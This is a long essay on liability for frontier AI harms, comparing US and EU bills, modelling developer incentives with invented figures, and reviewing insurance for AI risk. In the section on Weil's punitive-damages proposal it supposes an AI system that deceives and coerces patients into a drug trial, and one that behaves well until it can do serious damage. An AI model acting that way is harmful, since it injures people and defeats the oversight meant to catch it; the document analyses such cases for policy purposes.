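The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller injuries. It designates frontier models as products under state law, even when the developer delivers them as a service, and designates their developers as manufacturers. It sets no minimum amount of harm, but the model must be capable of causing death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or major infrastructure disruption if it operates without meaningful human control.

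The owner of the burnt flat would still have to prove a defect under her state's existing tests. The bill adds factors that the court must consider:

- whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing
- the developer's protection against misuse, theft and other foreseeable risks
- the quality and independence of testing before release
- warnings to deployers and users

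A stop button would carry little weight if the assistant turned on the oven while everybody was asleep. These factors concern reasonable care, so a developer with excellent controls and tests would be much more likely to avoid liability than under the ARCH Act.

Claimants get help with evidence similar to that under the European rules. Developers must keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer cannot produce them, the court may infer that they would have been unfavourable to the developer. Unlike the European presumption, which is mandatory and can establish the defect itself, this inference is optional and applies only to the factors that the missing records concern.

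The bill lists one real exemption. A developer is not the manufacturer if somebody else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and the alteration caused the harm. The developer has to prove both. Ordinary fine-tuning does not count, nor does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. Developers know that people remove safeguards from downloaded models, so an open-weight developer would rarely qualify.

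The bill does not create its own right to sue or list the losses it covers. It relies on each state's product liability law, which generally allows claims for injury and property damage but is much more restrictive about purely financial loss. Hugging Face would therefore gain little, especially if the state also requires a sale or commercial distribution. However, the institute's definition of a frontier developer could cover some small companies. It includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model *or* has exceeded the computing threshold, whereas the ARCH Act requires both. A start-up that maintains its own modified copy of an open model might therefore be a frontier developer under the institute's bill but exempt under the ARCH Act.

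### What three congressional proposals change in the claimant's proof

#### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim that can be established in four ways. The claimant can prove that the developer designed the system carelessly, that the developer carelessly failed to give adequate warnings, that the system did not meet an express promise, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer is liable even if it took all possible care.

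The owner of the flat would probably begin by arguing that the design was defective. She has to show that a reasonable alternative, such as an assistant that asks for confirmation before using an oven, would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. She does not have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The court may also infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. A product that breaks a relevant safety rule is automatically defective, but compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour.

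But the bill attaches the alternative-design requirement and the helpful inference to the first route, careless design, and mentions neither for strict liability. A claimant could argue that she does not need to propose an alternative design under strict liability. The developer would answer that the word "defective" requires a comparison with other designs, because without one the court cannot tell a defect from an unavoidable risk.

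The bill covers an unusually wide range of losses, including financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so it would fill much of the gap that Ramakrishnan calls a remedial black hole. The man who lost his work permit could sue if he proved one of the four routes. The factories might not be able to, because the bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue but does not list companies, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business".

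The bill also has no size threshold. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses statistical or other computational methods to help with decisions, so a two-person company selling a scheduling tool could face the same claims as OpenAI. Successful claimants can recover their lawyers' fees, which makes small claims worth bringing but also gives lawyers more reason to file them. Small firms have a better argument against this bill than against the ARCH Act.

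The AI LEAD Act would give claimants four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, according to the sponsors' summary (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). States could keep stronger protections. The bill would apply to every suit filed after enactment, including suits over earlier harm, which raises due process and fairness concerns, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. These concerns seem most serious for strict liability, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution in 2024 cannot go back and decide not to sell the product.

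#### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Its liability provisions closely follow the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg, claimants could sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, and would not need to show an alternative design if the existing one was manifestly unreasonable. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that individuals could sue.

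Two years after enactment, the draft would also repeal Section 230, the federal immunity for online platforms that carry other people's content. A claimant would then no longer have to show that a chatbot's output falls outside that immunity. The draft would instead treat a breach of its separate duty of care for chatbots as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act.

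#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further and would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as a way to clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan released it on 7 October 2026, the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

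Such a rule would remove the most contested element of a negligence claim by Hugging Face, which is whether OpenAI's test environment was reasonable. The problem of financial loss might remain. The draft could complement Trahan's other bill, the FRONTIER Act, by letting victims sue when a developer passes that act's inspections but still causes harm.

### Dividing the loss between developers and deployers

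Treasury Secretary Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks want existing liability law to keep AI companies careful. But as Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the law has not settled whether the company that built a model or the one that deployed it should pay. The proposals differ on this question.

Suppose the fire causes $5 million of harm. The model was defective, and the start-up contributed by connecting it to the oven without a safety timer. A court assigns 80% of the responsibility to the developer and 20% to the start-up, which has $2 million in assets. Under joint and several liability, the owner can claim the whole $5 million from either company, and the one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other.

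| Law | Whom the owner can collect from | If the developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Either company, for the full amount | The start-up, for the full amount |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Either company, "to the extent" that it was a proximate cause | The start-up, to the same extent |
| AI LEAD Act, model not substantially modified | The developer | The start-up, for everything the developer would have owed |
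| AI LEAD Act, model substantially modified by the start-up | Both, though the wording leaves the amounts unclear | The start-up, probably for its own portion at least |

The ARCH Act does not apply because the harm is too small. In a catastrophe, it would make all frontier developers that contributed to the model jointly liable. It would exempt independent deployers, cloud providers, users and universities from this liability, but they would remain liable under ordinary law for their own carelessness, so the factories could also sue the logistics company.

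Both the Frontier AI Product Liability Act and the AI LEAD Act are badly worded on joint liability. In the first, "to the extent" could mean that the start-up owes only its $1 million share. The second makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which combines liability for the whole harm with liability for only a portion of it. If one company cannot pay, the difference between full and partial liability could be millions of dollars for the owner.

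Under the AI LEAD Act, if the developer is in court and solvent, a judge must dismiss the claim against a deployer that neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place. The start-up would then owe $5 million for a fault that may have been entirely the developer's, and the owner would recover at most $2 million. This gives victims a defendant they would otherwise lack and encourages deployers to choose reliable suppliers, but it is hard on a small firm that cannot judge the finances of a foreign laboratory. The bill reduces the problem by requiring foreign developers to appoint a US agent to accept lawsuits on their behalf.

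In Europe, a small company that supplies a software component can agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer will not recover compensation from the supplier. The agreement does not affect the injured person's claim. This protection would not help the start-up in the example, because the start-up makes the finished product and the large company supplies the component.

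#### When a deployer becomes responsible for the model

A deployer that changes a model enough can take on the developer's liability. If the start-up had fine-tuned the model to operate appliances without asking first, the developer would probably remain the manufacturer under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, because such fine-tuning is foreseeable. Under the AI LEAD Act, the start-up could count as a developer if it made the change deliberately, the change altered the product's design or use, and the original developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The original developer would escape strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm.

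Under the EU directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. That is difficult for a neural network, because fine-tuning can change behaviour throughout the model, and an untouched part is harder to identify than in a car.

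Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make an operator liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know of the agent's hacking abilities and failed to add reasonable safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, the dispute would be about OpenAI's safeguards, as in a negligence claim, but the cost of responding to an intrusion already counts as a loss under the federal hacking statute.

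#### Contracts that move the loss downstream

A developer may be able to reverse a statute's division of the loss by contract. One major provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a term does not stop an injured third party from suing the developer. But if it requires the start-up to reimburse the developer, the start-up could pay $5 million even though the court assigned it only $1 million.

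Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills make such reimbursement clauses void, but they do not stop a developer from promising to reimburse its customers. The AI LEAD Act forbids contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability. A deployer's promise to reimburse the developer does not clearly do either, so the start-up might still be bound by it. The EU directive forbids terms that exclude liability to the injured person but mostly leaves businesses free to divide the cost among themselves.

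The institute argues for a ban on the grounds that deployers can do little to test or repair the underlying model. This is convincing for the start-up, which probably had to accept the developer's standard terms, but less so for a large bank that has its own engineers and insurance and would gladly take on some of the risk for a lower price. A legislature could ban reimbursement clauses only in contracts with small deployers, although developers might then charge those deployers more.

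## How liability prices risk and what immunity leaves unpriced

A liability rule determines who pays for an accident. It also affects how likely the accident is, because a developer that expects to pay has a financial reason to take care. Economists have modelled this incentive since the 1970s, and their standard model shows fairly precisely where each rule works and fails.

### What a company minimises

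Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on precautions. An accident would cause harm of L, and its yearly probability, p(x), falls as the company spends more. Society bears the cost of the precautions and the expected harm, so it wants this sum to be as small as possible:

x + p(x)L

Too much care is wasteful. Beyond the best level of spending, x*, each extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, works out what the company itself minimises under the two main liability rules, and immunity is easy to add:

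- **Immunity:** x alone. The cheapest choice is to spend nothing.
- **Strict liability:** x + p(x)L, the same sum as society's, so the company chooses x*.
- **Negligence, where courts require x\*:** x if the company spends at least x*, and x + p(x)L if it spends less. The company again chooses x*, because that is the cheapest way to avoid paying for accidents.

Negligence and strict liability produce the same level of care in the basic model. But a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm, while a court applying negligence also has to know how much care the company took and how much it should have taken.

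Suppose the company can pay only A, which is less than L. It then uses A instead of L in its own calculation, but the calculation for society still includes all of L.

### A $50 million precaution

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, a developer's model has a 0.4% chance of causing a $30 billion loss to strangers. For $50 million a year, the developer could have a team watch the model's agents around the clock, which would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm from $120 million a year to $30 million. The precaution would prevent $90 million in expected harm a year and costs $50 million, so society should want it.

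The two cost columns in the table assume that the developer could pay the full $30 billion. The negligence row also assumes that a court would always detect a missing precaution.

| Whose costs | Without the precaution | With it | Assets the developer needs before it takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $120 million | $80 million | |
| Developer, immunity | Nothing | $50 million | No amount is enough |
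| Developer, strict liability | $120 million | $80 million | About $16.7 billion |
| Developer, negligence | $120 million | $50 million | $12.5 billion |

The last column comes from replacing $30 billion with A. Under either liability rule, a developer that skips the precaution expects to pay 0.4% of A. Under strict liability, taking the precaution has an expected cost of $50 million plus 0.1% of A, so it is worthwhile only if 0.3% of A exceeds $50 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing after an accident, so the precaution is worthwhile if 0.4% of A exceeds $50 million.

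A developer with $14 billion falls between the two thresholds. Skipping the precaution costs the developer $56 million a year. Taking it costs $64 million under strict liability but only $50 million under negligence.

Developers also worry about customers, regulators and their own consciences, so immunity would not eliminate their spending on safety. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies in which the reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. Immunity would remove much of that pressure too, because it ends cases early.

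### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) was an early formal treatment of how this affects the care defendants take. Shavell found that judgment-proof defendants take too little care under both strict liability and negligence. The problem is less severe under negligence because proper care removes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

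The assets that matter are those victims can collect, including insurance. A developer's market value may be a poor guide to these, because it could collapse after a catastrophe, and a rich company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that victims may also be unable to collect from a foreign developer if it has few assets in the country where they were hurt.

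The difference between the rules can be larger when a precaution limits the size of a disaster. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would take all the developer's assets, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might keep its assets after a disaster if it had chosen the safer release.

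Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows that negligence has limits here too. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. The risk is 2% without precautions, and three safety regimes are available. One of the last two columns adds the expected harm to the cost of each regime, and the other adds the developer's expected payment.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for society | Total for the developer under strict liability |
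|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. A negligence rule would give this developer a reason to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan thinks it provides a significant incentive to adopt either. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is cheaper than its $60 million total under the basic regime. But the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose by taking no precautions. If courts required it, the developer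 would go back to the basic regime and accept being negligent. The developer would need about $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive regime was worth buying, so a very demanding standard can produce less safety than a moderate one when the company has less money.

Economists also dispute how general Shavell's result is. His model treats care as effort that uses up none of the company's assets. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. One reason is that a company heading for bankruptcy pays for care partly with money its victims would otherwise have received. This makes almost no difference to a developer that spends $50 million out of many billions. In the first example, it lowers the threshold under strict liability from $16.67 billion to $16.65 billion. It could matter for a start-up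 that spends much of its capital on safety. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also challenge the usual ranking and describe a case in which negligence can be worse for society than strict liability, equally good or better.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have paid himself. For a developer with $6 billion insuring against a $30 billion loss, the share would be four-fifths. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium accordingly, but it is far from certain that insurers can do this for frontier AI.

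### Unpriced risk as a subsidy

Unpriced risk is expected harm to others that does not appear in the costs of the company creating it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, sees risk of this kind as the core policy problem of frontier AI. The first example shows how much of it each rule leaves:

- **Immunity:** The developer skips the precaution and strangers bear $120 million a year.
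- **Strict liability, developer with $10 billion:** The developer still skips the precaution. It expects to pay $40 million, and strangers bear the other $80 million.
- **Negligence, developer with $30 billion:** The developer takes the precaution and strangers bear the remaining $30 million.
- **Strict liability, developer with $30 billion:** The developer takes the precaution and also pays for the remaining harm, so no risk is unpriced.

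Compared with strict liability, immunity benefits a developer financially much as a government grant would, but it appears in no budget and no legislature votes on the amount. Economists have tried to estimate a similar hidden subsidy to nuclear power. When an accident happens, the injured people pay most of the cost. Some of it reaches their insurers, whose other customers then pay higher premiums, and taxpayers contribute if the government funds hospital care or disaster relief.

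The subsidy is also larger for more dangerous companies, a pattern that a government paying developers directly would be unlikely to choose. Under immunity, a developer that takes the precaution spends $50 million and leaves $30 million of unpriced risk. A careless competitor spends nothing on it and leaves $120 million of unpriced risk, so it can charge lower prices.

Someone who thinks negligence is the right rule could object that a careful developer owes strangers nothing for the remaining $30 million, and that the subsidy from immunity should be measured against existing law. Measured that way, the subsidy is still $90 million a year, which is the extra harm strangers bear because immunity removes the developer's legal reason to take the precaution.

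Liability matters less for customers who understand the risk. They will pay less for a dangerous product, so the developer has a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits, as Shavell notes. Strangers such as the 400 factory owners have no such influence.

#### Too much of a risky activity

Companies also do more of a dangerous activity when its risk is unpriced. Suppose the developer could launch a second service with the same risks and the same $50 million precaution. The service would earn $70 million a year before these costs. Assume for now that nobody else benefits from it.

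With the precaution, the service costs society $80 million a year, so it isn't worth launching. A solvent developer would not launch it under strict liability, because launching would lose it $10 million. Under negligence, the developer would launch the service, take the precaution and keep $20 million, while strangers bore a risk worth $30 million. Under immunity, it would skip the precaution and keep $70 million, while strangers bore a risk worth $120 million.

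Shavell explains that negligence allows too much activity because courts examine how carefully people do something but rarely how much of it they do. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Weil expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have trained and released a poorly understood model at all.

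Ramakrishnan disagrees, saying that releasing a model when substantial danger remains can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania case in which the court said a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself against a claim by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Those that had answered such claims said they had taken reasonable precautions.

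Ramakrishnan seems right about a single decision to release a dangerous model, which a jury can judge much as it would judge the sale of a dangerous drug. Weil's point is stronger when the number of copies of an agent grows gradually. If each copy adds a tiny risk, a court would struggle to say that running two million was reasonable and three million was not.

### Weil's proposal: charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

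No compensation rule works for the very largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and Weil observes that a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse.

Weil's solution, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make the developer pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and cannot recruit enough patients honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But a system that deceives people this way might have done something far worse, so Weil would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the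 developer took by training or deploying it.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- CP is the claimant's ordinary damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate.
- EP measures how closely the claimant's kind of injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve this injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
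- EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harm.

In an invented example, the trial system created a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, so N is $500 million. It also did $100 million of ordinary harm, $20 million to the deceived patients and $80 million to people hurt by simple calculation errors. EP is 1 for deception and 0.25 for calculation errors, so the average weighted by harm is 0.4.

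The deceived patients would receive punitive damages of $500 million × 0.2 × 2.5, or $250 million, in addition to their $20 million. The other victims would share the other $250 million, although they suffered four times as much harm. The developer would pay the full $500 million and could best reduce future punitive damages by making its next system more honest.

#### Estimating the probability

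The formula depends on N, which nobody knows how to measure well. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that a capable system would do it. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum, because the evaluators will have missed some of the ways. They would have to use only what a reasonable developer could have known at the time, so they could not use the fact that the accident happened to raise the estimate.

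Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure and thinks that juries can choose one from a reasonable range. That range could be enormous. If one credible expert puts the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million, the figure is either $5 billion or $5 million. Even a tiny probability of extinction gives a huge figure. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion.

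His approach to CT raises another difficulty. The formula uses expected harm, but he suggests that a court can estimate the harm the system actually did. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems produced a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $50 million for a risk worth $500 million. To charge the full amount, the court would have to award $5 billion in that one case, and it would need to estimate how many dangerous systems had never injured anyone.

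#### Too few warnings

Punitive damages for small accidents can deter catastrophes only if the accidents are much more common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $20 billion, the damages could account for a $20 trillion catastrophe. With only ten warning accidents per catastrophe, the limit is $200 billion. If a system behaved well until it could do serious damage, there would be no earlier accidents for which courts could award punitive damages. Weil thinks regulators may need to approve models in advance to address such risks.

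Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making catastrophes less likely, for instance by stopping a system from deceiving patients without changing its willingness to deceive anyone else. In the LessWrong discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why the formula must give great weight to the connection between the injury and the catastrophic risk. This helps as long as some compensable harm remains, because a developer that prevented every small accident would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its model.

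American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others' rights, whereas Weil's awards depend on the size of the risk. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they significantly exceeded a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages. The deceived patients in the example would get punitive damages of 12.5 times their compensatory damages.

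Because of these problems, the formula seems more useful for deciding which accidents deserve a heavier penalty than for calculating the penalty. A court can recognise that deception by an AI system is a worse sign than a calculation error without knowing whether N is $5 million or $5 billion.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

The model assumes that a developer receives all the benefits of its product. If the second service from the earlier example also saved strangers $25 million a year, its total benefit would be $95 million and its total cost $80 million, so launching it would benefit society overall. A developer under strict liability would still cancel it, because it would bear the full cost and receive only $70 million of the benefit. Under negligence, the developer would launch it.

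Ramakrishnan bases an objection to strict liability on benefits like these. Weil replies that if AI is worth more than its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for those risks through higher prices. This argument holds only for benefits to paying customers. For benefits to everyone else, Weil recommends subsidizing useful AI development.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what a model says to a particular user. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer about safe doses of a common medicine is worth $5 to the user, earns the developer two cents, and causes ten cents of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer loses eight cents on average each time the model answers, so it will train the model to refuse. A $1 billion grant for AI research would not change this. Only a payment for each useful answer would, and no government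 could administer that for every question people ask.

This is a good argument against making developers strictly liable for everything their models do. It is a much weaker argument for immunity, because a negligence rule, if courts apply it correctly, doesn't make developers liable for giving a justified answer.

### Competitive races

A company in a race has a further reason to skip precautions. Suppose the first company to reach some capability will earn $20 billion, and the delay from taking the $50 million precaution would lower a developer's chance of being first by one percentage point. This adds $200 million to the private cost of a precaution that saves at most $120 million in expected damages, so the developer skips it even if it could pay for every accident. Society loses much less from the delay, since a competitor would probably reach the same capability soon afterwards.

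Weil acknowledges that liability cannot fully correct races of this kind. It also cannot make a developer pay for publishing technical details that help slower competitors catch up, even if the leaders respond by becoming careless. Even developers that pay for all the harm they cause will do too little safety research, because competitors can copy good ideas without paying for them. Weil suggests prizes and public funding for this research.

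Liability could make a race worse once a company is in financial trouble. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer with $5 billion learns that it will probably owe $8 billion for an accident. If it acts cautiously, its owners will be left with nothing. If it rushes out a dangerous product that has a 10% chance of earning $10 billion, they have a 10% chance of keeping $7 billion, and they lose nothing more if the product causes a second disaster. A negligence rule reduces the temptation a little, because recklessness now could hurt the company in the trial over the first accident.

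### Errors by courts

The $12.5 billion threshold under negligence holds only if the court always detects the missing precaution. If the chance of detection is q, the threshold becomes $12.5 billion divided by q. At 75%, it reaches $16.7 billion, and negligence loses its advantage over strict liability. Below about 42%, even a developer that could pay the full $30 billion would skip the precaution.

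Claimants must also prove that the omission caused their loss. If they have an 80% chance of proving the omission and then a 70% chance of proving causation, q is 56% and the threshold rises to about $22.3 billion. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that causation will be especially hard to prove for AI because nobody can trace how a missing safety test led to a particular output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of good claims. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed a proper warning.

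Courts can also make the opposite mistake and find a careful company negligent. If this happened in 20% of accidents, the careful developer would expect to pay $6 million a year. It might spend almost that much on extra procedures that reassured juries without making anyone safer. Shavell credits Craswell and Calfee with showing in 1986 that such uncertainty can lead to excessive care. Strict liability avoids disputes about care but probably produces more lawsuits.

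### The incentive not to investigate

Liability can discourage companies from looking for risks, because claimants can use internal reports as evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that a test report can help prove that the product caused the injury, and can lead to punitive damages by showing that the company knew of the danger. The company can also use the report to show that it was diligent, but the report would help little if it recorded a serious danger and the company did nothing. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive to look for risks especially worrying for frontier AI, because the companies themselves hold so much of the knowledge about its risks.

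Strict liability would remove the question of whether the developer knew enough to be at fault, but punitive damages would remain, and evidence about the cause of an accident would become even more costly to the developer. Ramakrishnan's example is the choice between hosting a model, which creates logs of what users do, and releasing its weights, which does not. To illustrate with invented figures, hosting creates $100 million of expected harm, 80% of which victims can trace to the developer, while releasing the weights creates $200 million, of which they can trace 25%. Under strict liability the developer expects to pay $80 million for hosting but only $50 million for releasing the weights, so it has a reason to choose the more dangerous option.

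In Shavell's model, the remedy is to divide the damages by the chance that the developer is held liable. A victim of the hosted model would get 1.25 times the harm and a victim of the open model four times, so the developer would expect to pay $100 million for the hosted model or $200 million for the open one. The court would need to know both chances, and a company that could not pay the original damages could not pay four times as much.

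Negligence liability gives the developer some reason to choose hosting, because a jury may treat an unnecessarily risky release as careless. To prove negligence, claimants also have to investigate the company's decisions, and they sometimes uncover dangers that regulators missed. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls, where private lawsuits played a direct investigative role.

Immunity would make it less risky for a developer to write an internal report about a problem. But it would also prevent the lawsuits in which claimants might have uncovered the problem, and a developer that will never pay for an accident has less reason to find out how likely one is.

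Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change the incentive directly. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for such incidents or disclose them, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire investigators could be personally liable. Few directors could pay a noticeable share of $30 billion, but the threat might still persuade them to do so. He doubts that even these measures would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking that they do it properly.

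## Whether insurers can cover harm from frontier AI

Insurers investigate risks and charge companies a premium this year for a distant chance of a lawsuit, so they could do some of the checking that lawsuits leave undone. But in 2026 many American insurers were trying to exclude AI risks from their policies, and legislators may conclude that developers who cannot buy cover need immunity.

### How an insurer prices a risk

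An insurer first estimates how often claims will come (frequency) and how much each will cost (severity). Suppose it sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies that use AI agents, and each company has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. The insurer expects to pay ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, so it must charge each customer at least $10,000 a year plus a share of its running costs.

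The insurer also needs enough capital to survive a bad year. European rules, for instance, aim for enough to cover claims in 199 years out of 200. That amount depends on correlation, the tendency of claims to arrive together. If the agents fail independently, like house fires in different towns, the insurer will almost never face more than 19 claims in a year. But if all 1,000 companies rely on one model with a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The table assumes that investors want a 10% annual return on the capital they put at risk.

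| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in the bad year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $99 million |
| Premium per company, before running costs | $10,900 | $109,000 |

The expected harm is the same in both columns, but the shared model makes the premium ten times higher. Adding customers doesn't close the gap. With 10,000 customers, the premium falls to about $10,300 if failures are independent, because total losses become more predictable. If the customers share a model, the insurer needs $9.9 billion of capital and still has to charge $109,000. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says such a pool amounts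 to one large customer.

An insurer that is unsure of its figures adds a further loading to the premium. Mistakes in those figures are correlated too, because if the real chance of failure is 3%, it is 3% for every customer. An insurer that charged each customer $10,900 would then collect $10.9 million against expected claims of $30 million, even if the failures were otherwise independent.

### Nine tests of insurability

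Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether a private market can cover a new risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published its nine criteria in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, has applied them to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. In a summary of that work, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, single out maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry as the worst problems. CSIS counts these three criteria as failed, five as strained and one as met. (Its opening list of findings names loss frequency instead of average loss, but its own detailed analysis agrees with the association.)

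The **maximum possible loss** has to be small enough for the insurer to survive. The Geneva Association gives the example of a fault in an AI system for diagnosis or treatment planning, which could harm patients on a scale that overwhelms insurers. A limit on each policy caps what the insurer can lose on one customer, but the insurer still doesn't know how many customers will claim at once.

**Average loss** should be moderate and fairly predictable for a risk to be insurable, but generative AI has little claims history and its losses vary widely. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, since an insurer can price wrong answers and copyright claims separately, as it does theft and fire.

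**Information asymmetry** means that customers know much more than their insurer about how they use AI. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected losses of $20,000 a year and the other half $100,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges everyone the average of $60,000. The careful companies then leave because the price is too high, and the insurer has to charge the rest $100,000. Economists call this adverse selection. A related problem is moral hazard, where a company takes less care because somebody else will pay for its accidents.

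The association surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries in February 2025. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Strong interest was likely because all of them already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance, and the association advises caution about the willingness-to-pay figures. Heavy users and companies that had suffered severe failures were the keenest. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reports this as a warning of adverse selection, but a company that has had an accident may simply have learned that it needs insurance.

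The association had milder concerns about the other six criteria:

| Criterion | What the insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to estimate a rate | Uses vary and data is scarce, though the association expects enough claims in the medium term |
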